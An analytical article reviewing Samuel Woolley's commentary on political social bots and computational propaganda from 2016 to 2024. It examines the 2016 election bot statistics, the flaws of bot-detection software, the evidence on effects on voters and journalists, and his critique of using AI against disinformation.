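# Samuel Woolley's public commentary on bots and AI disinformation, 2016–2024

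## Who Woolley is and what he means by computational propaganda

Samuel Woolley is a communication scholar at the University of Pittsburgh. He studies how governments, political campaigns and ordinary citizens use software and social media to manipulate public opinion, and he helped coin the term "computational propaganda" for this activity. Much of his work concerns bots, which are programs that perform tasks online automatically, especially those that run social media accounts. From 2016 to 2024 Woolley also wrote for newspapers, magazines and think tanks. Journalists regularly quoted him, at first about automated Twitter accounts in the 2016 US presidential election and later about private messaging apps, paid influencers and generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request).

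### Career and funding

Woolley told Shipley in *Some Information about Misinformation*, an interview for the Seattle venue Town Hall, that his interest in the subject began with the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street, protests that relied heavily on social media. His *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists his later work. At the University of Washington he managed a project on political bots from 2014 to 2016, with $218,825 from the National Science Foundation. He co-founded the Computational Propaganda Project at the University of Oxford and directed its research from 2015 to 2017. He then founded the Digital Intelligence Lab at the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, and in 2019 moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where he set up the Propaganda Research Lab. Since 2024 he has held an endowed chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh. He is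 the chair's first holder, according to the university's profile, *Samuel Woolley*.

In the autumn of 2016, when reporters began to call him about the election, Woolley was the Oxford project's research director and a doctoral student in Seattle. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016), a memo dated nine days after the vote, lists his affiliation as the University of Washington. He received his doctorate there in 2018 for *Manufacturing Consensus*, a dissertation on the same election. Philip Howard chaired the dissertation committee, led the Oxford project and co-wrote several of Woolley's early articles. Such ties are not unusual, but they mean that agreement between the two men in print is the view of one research programme and not independent confirmation.

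Woolley calls himself an ethnographer, not a computer scientist; he learns about propaganda by spending time with the people who make it. *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (Woolley and Guilbeault, 2017) describes fieldwork that ran from February 2016 until after the November vote. It included canvassing for Bernie Sanders in New York, phoning voters for Hillary Clinton in Detroit, talking to crowds at Donald Trump's rallies and two failed attempts to get into Trump's campaign headquarters. It also included interviews with bot makers, digital strategists, security consultants and party officials, whose accounts often contradicted one another. This kind of work is good evidence of what operators intended and how they went about it, but much weaker evidence of results, because the strategists who admitted using bots often did not know whether the bots had changed what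 anyone read. Woolley needed other methods to show that bots had any effect, so the 2017 paper pairs his fieldwork with a network analysis of tweets.

Some of Woolley's funding came from the industry he writes about. Jigsaw, a research unit of Google, gave him a $50,000 fellowship in 2016–17 to study government-sponsored online hate mobs and bots. He also co-wrote a report and edited a taxonomy of social media bots for Jigsaw, and wrote a paper on chat apps for Google News Labs. Just Security's author page, *Samuel C. Woolley*, mentions the Jigsaw fellowship but does not list Google among his funders. The connection is relevant to readers of his commentary because Google owns YouTube, which he has named among the platforms that bots manipulate. The funding does not seem to have softened his criticism of the companies. In March 2020 he wrote in *Wired* that social media giants should pay for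 allowing misinformation.

Most of Woolley's funding came from foundations, including Ford, Hewlett, Knight, Omidyar and Open Society. By his own figures, the Texas lab alone had raised about $1.8 million. A lab that depends on grants for disinformation research has some incentive to present disinformation as a large problem. Most of the field has the same incentive, which is not a reason to reject any particular finding.

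### The commentary

Woolley's CV has a separate section for commentary. It contains 58 entries dated 2016 to 2024, of which he wrote 18 alone.

| Year | Pieces | Sole author | Co-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2017 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2018 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 2021 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The 58 pieces may include only 57 distinct articles, since two entries from October 2021, one in the *Toronto Star* and one for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, have nearly the same title. The Centre, a Canadian think tank where Woolley was a columnist from 2021 to 2023, published 14 of the pieces. The Brookings Institution's technology site published eight, *Wired* six, *Slate* five and *Quartz* three. The other outlets, which ranged from *Foreign Affairs* and the *New York Times*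 to *Teen Vogue*, published one or two each. Woolley had a co-author on every piece from 2016 and 2017, when bots became a national story, so the claims in them belong to Howard, Douglas Guilbeault, Tim Hwang and others as much as to him.

Woolley's book excerpts are entirely his own writing, but they were finished when the book was and appear without the surrounding chapter. MIT Technology Review's contributor page for him shows two posts. He files one, about the Trump campaign's 2020 phone app, under commentary. He files the other, a January 2020 argument that it is a mistake to fight AI bots with more AI, as an excerpt from his book *The Reality Game*. ProMarket also ran a piece based on the book that is missing from his commentary list, so the total of 58 covers only the pieces he chose to list.

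Quotations in other people's reporting need more care. Woolley lists about a hundred news stories and broadcasts from these years in which he appeared. In most of them, a reporter chose one or two of his sentences and built a story around them, under a headline he did not write. For example, the University of Pittsburgh publicised his remark to the *Texas Tribune* that Meta's plan to move content moderators to Texas had partly political motives. This opinion on a news event, given on request, carries less weight than an argument he set out at length.

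Woolley lists no articles in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Its 2017 article *Political bots are poisoning democracy* covered the Oxford team's country studies, but other people wrote it. Misattributing it to Woolley would matter because the article called for a ban on bots, and he had argued in print against treating all bots alike.

### The vocabulary

"Bot" is a loose word. In Woolley's chapter *Bots and Computational Propaganda* (2020) he calls it an umbrella term for many kinds of automated program and concedes that technologists disagree about what counts. A script that backs up a computer is a bot, and so is the software behind a fake Twitter user. When he speaks of bots in connection with propaganda he usually means social bots, which he described to Frauenfelder, in *The Rise of Computational Propaganda*, as software that runs or automates a social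 media profile. A simple one draws on a stock of phrases that its programmer has written and posts them with links to articles. Others write nothing at all and only retweet, and their makers sell that service to whoever will pay. A group of such bots working together is a botnet. (In computer security the same word usually means a network of hijacked machines.)

In the 2016 Oxford memo, Kollanyi and colleagues instead defined bots as the accounts, not the programs that run them. The distinction affects counting because one program can run a thousand accounts, and a program and a person can use the same account at different times.

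In 2017, Woolley and Guilbeault defined a political bot as one that mimics a real person in order to manipulate public opinion. Speaking to Frauenfelder, Woolley defined political bots more broadly, as social bots "that do political things online", which includes a good deal that nobody would call propaganda. The 2020 chapter's definition falls between these two, describing accounts "often built to look and act like real people".

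The definition of "computational propaganda" has widened over time. Woolley and Howard first defined it in 2016 as an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" directed at manipulating public opinion. By 2020 Woolley was describing it as the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to deliberately spread misleading information on social media, which also covers people who do the work by hand. The definition in his short biography at Just Security is broader still. It covers attempts to manipulate opinion through social media "and other digital tools", with no automation required. That wording makes it hard to exclude an ordinary misleading campaign advertisement on Facebook. The 2020 definition is the most useful of the three because it includes both the means and the deception.

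Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, and misinformation is false content spread without that intent. In *Samuel Woolley wants you to read to the end of this article*, a January 2020 interview with the news-verification company Factal, Woolley illustrated the first with a government that denies an event it knows took place, and the second with a grandmother who shares a false article in good faith. The same message can be either, depending on who spreads it. Woolley and Monaco, in *Amplify the Party, Suppress the Opposition*, discuss false messages about voting that anonymous accounts spread and bots amplified. Whoever launched such a message was spreading disinformation, and a voter who believed it and passed it on was spreading misinformation. Bots have no intentions, but, as Woolley told his Seattle audience, "there's a person behind every bot", so their posts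 have to be classed by the purpose of the people running them.

Other researchers also distinguish misinformation from disinformation. MediaWell's research review *Defining "Disinformation"* (2019) reports that scholars have settled on intent as the dividing line, but that intent is notoriously hard to establish, so it may be best to discuss the two together. Anyone who works from tweets alone faces this difficulty, and Woolley's interviews with operators are one of the few ways around it.

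Woolley told Factal that he avoids the phrase "fake news" because the people who make and spread false stories have taken it over. Leaders who benefit from polarisation use it against reporters and academics. He counted his own team among the targets because President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines had dismissed Oxford as a school for stupid people. According to the MediaWell review, most scholars of disinformation also avoid the phrase. It still appears in the titles of some of Woolley's articles, though editors usually write the titles.

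### Trolls, cyborgs and two test cases

Some fake accounts are run by people rather than software. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that posed as Americans online around the 2016 election, employed paid trolls, who wrote posts themselves under false identities. Charlotte Magazine's *Clemson Profs Unveil Russian Trolls' Information War, Tweet By Tweet* describes how two Clemson University professors, Linvill and Warren, gathered roughly two million of the agency's tweets from June 2015 to the end of 2017. When Twitter disabled an account, its operators opened another. A "cyborg" account falls between a troll and a bot because it mixes automated posting with human input. Howard (2016), in *Inside Trump's 'cyborg' Twitter army*, repeats this three-way division from a *Politico* story about the Oxford research.

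The *Los Angeles Times* has a program called Quake Bot that writes and posts stories about earthquakes. It would publish misinformation if its data were wrong, but it has no political purpose and does not pretend to be anyone, so it is not a political bot under any of Woolley's definitions. @congressedits, a Twitter account that automatically reported anonymous Wikipedia edits made from inside the US Congress, is harder to classify. It clearly did political things online, so it fits the definition Woolley gave Frauenfelder, but it did not imitate or deceive anyone, so it does not fit the one he published with Guilbeault. In the 2020 chapter he lists bots of this type among the varieties of political bot, and a few pages later he praises bots that expose political wrongdoing. The meaning of a claim that political bots were active in an election therefore depends on which definition the writer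 is using.

A volunteer who lends an account to software is a still harder case. In February 2017, the *Washington Post* profiled Daniel John Sobieski, a 68-year-old retiree, in a story the Daily Herald reprinted as *How a Chicago man posts hundreds of pro-Trump tweets each day*. Sobieski wrote his own tweets and loaded them into scheduling programs, which posted them in loops while he ate and slept. His two accounts sent more than 1,000 tweets a day, a practice he compared to a soapbox. Jonathan Albright, a media analytics researcher, found that they were two of the three most prolific accounts using major pro-Trump hashtags in the last two weeks of the campaign.

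Software ran his profiles for much of the day, so they were bots by the broad definition. But they expressed a real supporter's own opinions and impersonated no one, so they were not bots by the definition that requires impersonation. The *Post* called him a cyborg. It also noted that the Oxford team's category of "highly automated accounts" included both bots and cyborgs. In the 2016 memo, that category meant accounts that posted at least 50 times a day with the election hashtags the team tracked. A total for the category measures volume, so readers can't use it to work out how many of the apparent supporters did not exist.

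### Bots as tools, 2014–2016

Woolley had raised both of these worries, volume and impersonation, before the 2016 campaign began. In December 2014, he and Howard published *Bad News Bots* on TechPresident, a site about politics and technology. They argued that bots clog online conversation and, worse, pass as real people in users' social networks. They compared bots to push polls, in which a campaign spreads attacks on an opponent disguised as an opinion survey.

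The article is mainly a warning, and not always a careful one. It lists 13 countries where "robotic lobbying tactics" had appeared, then adds that bots made up over 60 percent of online traffic. That figure covers all automated traffic and doesn't measure how much of it was propaganda. Some of the practical advice also aged quickly. The article tells readers to look for missing profile pictures and for accounts that follow many people but have few followers. Woolley later told Frauenfelder that such signs were becoming obsolete because bot makers knew them too. Despite the warning, the last of the article's five recommendations is that activists should learn to program and consider using bots themselves, while bearing in mind that this could add to the clutter.

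The "botifesto" of February 2016 makes a much fuller case for good bots. It came out of a workshop that Woolley led at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Woolley, boyd and colleagues (2016), thirteen authors in total, published it in the online magazine *Motherboard* as *How to Think About Bots*. Its main idea is that bots are semi-autonomous. A bot's behaviour depends partly on what its programmer intended and partly on inputs the programmer cannot foresee, which complicates responsibility but does not remove it. One example is the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on random purchases from an online black market. It bought MDMA, and Swiss police seized the laptop. The prosecutor later dropped the charges, citing the public interest in the questions the work raised, although the artists had said they took responsibility for what the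 bot did.

The authors were enthusiastic about bots in journalism, describing them as a "civic prosthetic" that could watch institutions for longer than any reporter could. They wanted rules against particular conduct, such as automated abuse or undue influence on how people vote. They opposed any policy that would "simply blacklist all bots", because it would remove useful and funny bots along with the propaganda. They admitted that telling a helpful nudge from a manipulative one was tricky, and did not explain how a platform should do it.

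The titles of Woolley's other articles from the time show the same mixture. He published "Bring on the bots" with Hwang in 2015 and a piece with Howard on bots as a tool for journalism in March 2016. By May of that year, he and Howard were warning in *Wired* that fake followers could wreck the election. He never quite gave up the earlier view, and the 2020 chapter still has a section called "Bots for Democratic Good", but after the spring of 2016 editors and reporters wanted the warnings from him.

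## Bots and false popularity in the 2016 election

In 2016, Woolley warned that bots could make a candidate look more popular than he was, and that this appearance would then attract real support, even if the bots persuaded no one directly. In their 2017 paper, Woolley and Guilbeault called this "manufactured consensus", the use of bots to create an illusion of popularity for a candidate who "might otherwise be on the political fringes".

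### From fake followers to real voters

In their May *Wired* article, *Bots Unite to Automate the Presidential Election*, Woolley and Howard (2016) described three Twitter bots with Latino names that praised Trump after he won the Nevada caucuses. They also cited an estimate from TwitterAudit, a site that checks followers, that one in four of Trump's followers was fake. Many of these accounts did nothing, but Woolley and Howard thought they mattered because "they still exaggerate a candidate's popularity". They added that the other candidates had similar ratios, which makes fake followers a poor explanation of why Trump in particular did well.

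A better example came a month earlier, when Patrick Ruffini, a Republican strategist, published a list of nearly 500 accounts. They were urging people to report Ted Cruz, Trump's rival for the nomination, to the communications regulator over his automated phone calls. Woolley and Guilbeault write that most of the accounts had no followers and copied one another's messages. In one month they sent almost 2 million tweets, 400,000 of them about Trump, and retweeted his social media director nearly 15,000 times. Many vanished or went quiet after Ruffini shared the list. The accounts also posted marketing spam, which Woolley told The Daily Dot was common because a firm that sells bot followers often works for many clients at once.

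Algorithms and journalists then treat the inflated numbers as real. In *The Atlantic* in November 2016, Woolley and Guilbeault wrote that followings, polls and statistics "are only as viable as the tools used to get to them" (reproduced on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Sam Woolley* page). If enough bots post a hashtag, Twitter may list it as trending and show it to people who follow none of them. Woolley therefore rejected a suggestion by the host of Software Engineering Daily (2017) that bots which talk only to each other are harmless. He still held this view when he told Fortune (2023) that most bots exist to amplify content, not to persuade.

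Woolley told The Daily Beast, in *How Pro-Trump Twitter Bots Spread Fake News*, that some botnets were probably built "to create an illusion of massive online political traction for Trump". He expected undecided voters to join what looked like the winning side (a bandwagon effect) and opponents who felt outnumbered to keep quiet, which would make that side look larger still (a "spiral of silence").

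The evidence that bots inflate counts is clear, but the evidence that they make topics trend is weaker, and the evidence that they influence voters is weaker still. When Twitter purged malicious accounts in July 2018, radical-right politicians in Europe lost followers, according to PoliSciData's *Radical Right Politicians Lose Followers After Twitter Purge of Bots*. An account published by Literary Hub describes how bots pushed the hashtag #MacronLeaks onto Twitter's trending lists just before the French election of 2017, although Emmanuel Macron won easily. Woolley and Guilbeault offered mostly theory about the effect on voters, and used the word "theoretically" themselves.

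In *Wired*, Woolley and Howard proposed as a remedy that Twitter and Facebook mark fake users "with big red flags". They noted that the companies could already tell when a message came through the interface that programs use. The proposal would have helped against Ruffini's 500 accounts, but it would also have flagged anyone who used a scheduling program, unless the companies had some further way to distinguish those people from fake users.

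### The five-to-one ratio

Reporters paired this argument with a figure from the Oxford team's memo of 17 November 2016. Kollanyi and colleagues collected tweets with any of 47 election hashtags from 1 to 9 November and analysed 18.9 million of them, from 3.7 million users. They found 4,160 highly automated accounts, about one user in 900, which produced 17.9 percent of the tweets. These accounts posted about five times as many tweets with only pro-Trump hashtags as with only pro-Clinton hashtags.

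The ratio combines two differences between the camps, which the memo's own figures make it possible to separate.

| | Pro-Trump hashtags only | Pro-Clinton hashtags only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10,426,547 | 3,618,778 | 2.9 |
| Share from highly automated accounts | 22.9% | 13.6% | 1.7 |
| Tweets from highly automated accounts | about 2.39 million | about 0.49 million | 4.9 |
| Tweets from all other accounts | about 8.04 million | about 3.13 million | 2.6 |

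Multiplying 2.9 by 1.7 gives 4.9, which the team rounded to five. Most of the gap therefore came from the greater volume of pro-Trump traffic. If automation had been equally common on both sides, highly automated pro-Trump tweets would still have outnumbered the other side's by 2.9 to one.

The last row is a rough test of manufactured consensus. Trump's lead on these hashtags was 2.9 to one, and would have been 2.6 to one without the highly automated accounts. Those accounts made his support look larger, but most of the lead came from accounts that the team did not class as automated. The calculation can't show how many people posted because bots had already made a hashtag popular. Woolley came close to conceding that much of the consensus was real in a passage of his 2020 book, excerpted in The Economist's *Digital disinformation is destroying society but we can fight back*, where he wrote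 that the bogus traffic had legitimised fringe views "that turned out to be supported by a lot of people".

The pro-Trump and pro-Clinton labels are also imprecise, because the team sorted tweets by hashtag rather than by content. The pro-Trump list included #Trump, so a tweet attacking him with only that tag counted as support. Likewise, a tweet attacking Clinton with only #Hillary or #Clinton counted as support for her.

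Kollanyi and colleagues also wrote that the gap widened from four to one at the first debate to five to one by election day. Their figures for the three debates and the election were 4.4, 4.2, 6.9 and 4.9, so the gap peaked at the third debate instead of widening steadily. They tracked a different number of hashtags each time, from 47 to 72, and cautioned readers about comparing the samples.

They called the automation "deliberate and strategic", partly because it dropped off after the vote. But a supporter who spent all day posting for Trump would also have had less reason to continue once he had won, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell bots from people.

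### How the figures changed in the retelling

The memo's ratio compares tweets, but people retelling it often made it a ratio of bots. The *New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Pro-Trump Chatbots Flooded Social Media* (2016), reported that an "automated army" of pro-Trump chatbots had overwhelmed Clinton's by five to one. A reader would assume that there were five times as many pro-Trump programs and that they had some ability to hold a conversation, but the team hadn't measured either.

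The researchers also confused the number of tweets with the number of accounts. After the first debate, they counted 576,178 automated pro-Trump tweets and 136,639 for Clinton, figures that The Next Web (2017) repeated. Howard told the BBC that if you picked out a heavily automated account, the odds were four to one that it was a bot tweeting for Trump. That follows from the tweet counts only if the accounts on both sides posted equally often. In his 2017 interview with Software Engineering Daily, Woolley said that hundreds of thousands of bots had tweeted for Trump and that "Trump bots outnumbered Clinton bots" five to one. He attributed this to his team's research, which had found 4,160 highly automated accounts in total. The worst error appeared on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, where a project description said that around 19 million bot accounts had tweeted for either candidate.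 That number almost certainly comes from the memo's count of 18.9 million tweets, most of which came from ordinary users.

Just before the vote, *Wired* attributed to Woolley an estimate that bots produced 80 percent of Trump's Twitter activity and 50 to 55 percent of Clinton's, a level it described as typical for prominent people. The passage appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Political Twitter Bots Will Rage This Election Day* (2016). "Activity" meant the likes, follows and retweets that each candidate received. The memo measured tweets that accounts sent, and 22.9 percent of the pro-Trump tweets were automated, so both figures could be right.

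The 80 percent figure is weak evidence because neither the *Wired* passage nor the November memo describes a method that could produce it. Calculating it would have required listing the accounts that followed, liked or retweeted Trump and testing a fair sample of them. A collection of hashtags is not enough for such a test. TwitterAudit had estimated in May that one in four of his followers was fake. A year later, Fortune (2017) wrote that Trump appeared to have a huge number of automated followers, but noted that the method for detecting fakes was not foolproof.

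### Fifty posts a day

Someone who is awake for 16 hours can reach the memo's threshold of 50 election posts a day by posting once every 19 minutes. Retweeting is easier because it takes only a couple of taps. A supporter who retweeted once a minute for half an hour at breakfast and half an hour in the evening would reach 60. This is obsessive, but a person could do it in the last week of a presidential campaign. The project description on the Oxford site put the limit for one person at several hundred messages a day, well above the threshold.

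Organised volunteers could also make messages look more popular than they were. Morrissey's *A Behind-The-Scenes Look At Trump's "Twitter Rooms"* cites a *Politico* report on groups called "Trump Rooms", in which people who were not especially skilled with computers multiplied one another's tweets a hundredfold or more. Their traffic would have looked coordinated because it was, but people ran the accounts.

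Kollanyi and colleagues wrote that very active people might reach the threshold, especially by retweeting, and that probably "not all of these are bot accounts". They also expected to miss bots that posted rarely. The rule works well for the 20 busiest accounts, which averaged over 1,300 tweets a day, a rate nobody keeps up by hand for nine days. But all 4,160 accounts together averaged about 90 a day, so many of them must have tweeted at a rate that a devoted person can reach.

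The host of Software Engineering Daily pressed Woolley on this, pointing out that marketing managers schedule 200 posts a day. Woolley replied that researchers should combine the timing of posts, the accounts a user interacts with, and what the posts say, though he granted that even this was "an imperfect method". The answer is sensible, but the rule behind the five-to-one ratio used only a crude version of one of these signals.

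### Detection by software

Other researchers used software that combines many signals, usually BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, an Indiana University program trained on examples of known bots and known people. It scores how bot-like an account is based on more than 1,000 features. Woolley and Guilbeault used it for the second half of their 2017 paper and counted any account with a score above 0.5 as a bot. They could score only 157,504 of about 1.8 million users, because the rest had closed or restricted their accounts or were otherwise inaccessible. Of those scored, 15,805, or 10 percent, were classified as bots.

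Woolley and Guilbeault then mapped who retweeted whom. Nearly a third of the bots in the main network were in its densely connected core, where each account had at least ten links, and real people had retweeted 695 of them. They concluded that bots had reached "positions of measurable influence". But one of the five most retweeted accounts classed as bots was @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's official account. Woolley and Guilbeault kept it in the analysis, although they had warned that the program often mistakes organisations for bots. Supporters retweeting their own candidate's campaign does not show that they were misled by a false consensus.

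Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. It describes a network of 15,904 people who had each retweeted at least one of the 695 bots. That is an average of at least 23 people per bot, but the paper gives the average as two.

The best-known estimate for 2016 comes from Bessi and Ferrara (2016). *Social Bots Distort the 2016 US Presidential Election Online Discussion* analysed 20 million tweets from 16 September to 21 October and, as Motherboard reported, attributed 19 percent of them to about 400,000 bots. The Oxford memo attributed a similar share of tweets, 17.9 percent, to about a hundredth as many accounts, so the two estimates do not confirm each other. Bessi and Ferrara's bots averaged fewer than ten tweets each in five weeks, compared with about seven for the other accounts in the sample, which means most of them did not tweet at high volume. Graham and Rizoiu studied 1.5 million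 accounts that tweeted about the first debate and judged only 4.8 percent to be clearly bots, according to IFLScience.

Later tests found the software unreliable. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran Botometer for three months on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. It misclassified accounts of both kinds, did worse in German than in English, and gave scores that drifted over time, so an account could change category without changing its behaviour. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) manually inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots. They found no social bots among them, and most of the accounts plainly belonged to ordinary people.

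A fairly good detector can fail this badly when bots are rare. If 1 percent of a million accounts are bots, a program that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of people will flag 9,000 bots and 99,000 people. A researcher who relies on the program will report that about 11 percent of accounts are bots, close to the share that Woolley and Guilbeault found, but more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts will belong to people.

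Gallwitz and Kreil's work undermines the large percentages, including some that Woolley relied on, and nobody has since produced better ones. In *AI swarms are mass producing credible misinformation. Democracy may get stung*, Naughton (2026) found estimates of the bot share on X, formerly Twitter, that ran from about 5 to 64 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil's result does not mean that political bots never existed, because they could inspect only accounts that were still online, and Twitter had presumably removed many of the most blatant ones. The accounts on Ruffini's list were recognizable without a classifier because they posted identical text.

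### Did it change votes?

Some of Woolley's informants doubted that bots helped campaigns. Jane, the pseudonym of a Republican National Committee employee, told him in May 2016 that campaigns at every level used bots and that the bots were a waste of money. "Likes and retweets don't equal votes," she said.

Woolley and Guilbeault replied that it was a "straw-man argument" to dismiss digital tactics because nobody could show a direct link between social media and votes. They wrote that the better question was whether bots could influence the flow of political information, which might later affect voting. That is reasonable, but they added that some researchers had tried to show a direct link to votes, with increasing success, and cited work by Bessi and Ferrara and by the Oxford team. Those studies counted tweets and did not measure how anyone voted. The 2017 paper nonetheless ends by raising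 the possibility that bots were "a key player" in helping social media tilt the election to Trump.

Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) examined a paper that had suggested bots influenced votes and found very little evidence in it that more tweets change how people vote.

The most careful study of individual voters concerns Russian accounts, many of them run by human trolls rather than bots. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election*, Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times during the campaign and linked their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. Posts from domestic news media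 and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is strong evidence against the idea that voters switched sides after seeing fake posts, but it bears less directly on Woolley's claim. The study covers one foreign operation on one platform and compares people who saw more of its posts with people who saw fewer. If fake accounts had made a topic trend and television had then covered it, both groups would have seen the coverage, and the comparison would have missed its effect.

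### Journalists and public figures

By 2020 Woolley had set aside the claim about votes, telling The Economist that it was "difficult to measure the effect of these efforts at, say, the ballot box". He said that he and his colleagues had instead been able to measure how well political bots got senior officials and popular pundits to spread dubious information without realising it. In the book excerpt printed alongside the interview, he argued that inflated numbers had forced journalists to take fringe stories more seriously and that the resulting coverage had spread those stories further.

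There are certainly cases of this. Business Insider's *Trump retweeted a Twitter bot* describes the president retweeting a post from an account that Twitter then suspended. The reply fairly answers anyone who treats the lack of a measured effect on votes as proof that bots had no effect. It does not answer the critique of detection, because showing that a bot influenced a reporter still requires knowing that the account was a bot. It also does not isolate what the bots contributed. A strategist who worked for Trump's campaign told Woolley that the candidate's plan was to talk so loudly and move so fast that the media could not keep up. Reporters had plenty of reasons to cover him other than follower counts.

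*Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024), a preliminary draft, attempts to test the claim about journalists directly. Changes to Twitter's programming interface from November 2022 disabled many bots. Singh used Botometer to estimate the share of bots among the accounts engaging with 382 members of Congress, then compared news coverage of the members before and after the changes. Members with a bot share of 20 percent appeared in about 1.55 fewer articles a day, compared with 0.32 fewer for those with a share of 6 percent. The average member appeared in about five articles a day. The drop was roughly three times as large in low-quality outlets as in high-quality ones.

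Woolley would predict this pattern, but the midterm elections took place in the same month and may also explain it. Singh found more bot activity around Democrats and members in close races. Coverage of a close race falls once it is over, and the Democrats lost control of the House that January, so these members might have dropped out of the news even without bots. The Botometer scores have the weaknesses described above, although averaging over many accounts per politician should reduce the random errors.

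Interviews with political reporters suggest a more limited influence. *Reporting on Congress*, a research note published in 2026, finds that Twitter substantially changed their daily routines but caused no major shift in norms such as objectivity and gatekeeping (deciding what deserves coverage). A trending topic could still affect what a reporter noticed, but an editor would have had other reasons to run the story.

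## The case against fighting AI bots with more AI

Like researchers, social media companies had trouble telling bots from people, but on a far larger scale, and from 2018 Facebook's answer was artificial intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the US Senate that year that within five to ten years AI would play a leading role in detecting and moderating hate speech, according to First Draft's *AI won't solve the problem of moderating audiovisual media*. He also told Congress that Facebook would use AI to find false news, though The Conversation's *How artificial intelligence can detect and create fake news* noted that he was vague about what this meant. Mike Schroepfer, the company's technology chief, called AI the only way to stop bad actors from exploiting the service, according to Strategic Study India's *AI has started cleaning up Facebook* (2018).

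On 8 January 2020, MIT Technology Review published *We're fighting fake news AI bots by using more AI. That's a mistake*, an excerpt from Woolley's book *The Reality Game*. Woolley's position was milder than the headline, which implies that platforms should not use AI against propaganda at all. According to the magazine's standfirst, AI defences "can only get us so far". According to OODA Loop's summary of the essay (2020), he concluded in favour of combining human labour and AI. The headline's phrase "AI bots" is also misleading, because Woolley begins by disputing that political bots ran on AI.

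### The argument

In the essay's opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Woolley says he has met many people who think machine learning lets political bots learn from their surroundings and hold sophisticated conversations. He found that people widely believed this about bots in the Brexit referendum, the 2016 US election and the Crimea crisis. Information Today's *An Internet Pioneer Delivers an Orwellian Warning in a Timely New Book* (2020) quotes a passage of the book in which he responds that "smart AI tools have played little to no role" in those events. The bots were simple programs, and hundreds of fake users would share one stock photo.

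Woolley thought propagandists used simple bots because they were cheap. In TNW's *What we learned from online propaganda expert, Samuel Woolley* (2020), he said that propagandists are pragmatists who use cheap, accessible tools, and that they would turn to machine-learning bots as these became cheaper.

It also doesn't count against AI defences on its own, since hundreds of accounts with the same photo should be easier for software to catch than a well-disguised network. But it does support a complaint about priorities, because Facebook was promising advanced technology in five to ten years when much of the problem was crude enough to tackle at once. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suggested a motive when he told Fortune (2021) that companies gain from overstating what AI can do "if it will deflect further regulation".

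Woolley doubted AI defences mainly because propagandists adapt to them. In the book excerpt that The Economist published, he writes that they were "making their people act more like bots, and their bots more like people" to confuse detection algorithms. They were also moving to WhatsApp, Telegram, TikTok and Instagram. When Google and Facebook began to require disclosure of who had paid for political advertisements, some propagandists moved their advertising to smaller sites with few rules.

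Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers behind Botometer, made the same point about detection in Marketplace's *How fake Twitter accounts spread misinformation and distort conversation* (2019), saying that if platforms build better algorithms, attackers can develop bots that are harder to detect. Fortune explained that AI works best on data that changes little over time, which is not true of disinformation. A classifier learns from past propaganda, and the operators it catches have the most reason to change their methods.

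In *The evolution of computational propaganda* (2020), an essay for the Knight Foundation, Woolley described an adaptation that bot detectors could not handle. He drew on his team's interviews with more than 80 consultants, data brokers and other operatives, most of them in the United States. Many said that they paid people with small online followings to post partisan content, including some disinformation, and that many of these people did not disclose the payments. One group claimed to manage over three million such influencers during the US election. That would be about one American in 110, so the figure sounds inflated. But even a few thousand would be a problem for bot detection, because they are real people with real accounts.

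In an interview with The Economist, Woolley also said he wanted fail-safes and monitoring so that nobody could turn defensive tools to harmful ends. He gave no example, but a government could use software for finding coordinated accounts to identify the organisers of a protest, because they coordinate online too.

He also argued that the causes were partly social, since polarisation online "mirrors the state of things offline". He told Factal that disinformation and polarisation feed each other, comparing disinformation to a wave and polarisation to the tide. If he was right, deleting a botnet removes some false content but leaves the audience that wants it.

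### When automation adds noise

Woolley told The Economist that AI would "have a role to play", and that groups in Mexico and Ukraine had successfully used bots to detect and expose malicious political bots. He then warned against fighting "noise with more noise". He did not explain how to tell a useful counter-bot from a noisy one, which makes the two remarks hard to reconcile.

His theory of manufactured consensus suggests judging a counter-bot by how much it adds to a topic's apparent popularity. Suppose 1,000 bots each post a hashtag 20 times, and a counter-bot replies to every post with a warning that repeats the hashtag. An algorithm that ranks topics by number of posts will count 40,000 instead of 20,000, so the counter-bot has doubled the topic's apparent popularity. A bot that publishes one list of suspect accounts a day, or reports them privately to the platform, adds almost nothing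 to the count.

Inaccurate detection is also a problem. If a bot publicly named every account flagged by the detector in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 10 percent of people, it would accuse 11 real people for each bot it exposed. The Mexican and Ukrainian projects are good counterexamples to the headline only if they avoided both problems, and Woolley mentions them too briefly to show whether they did.

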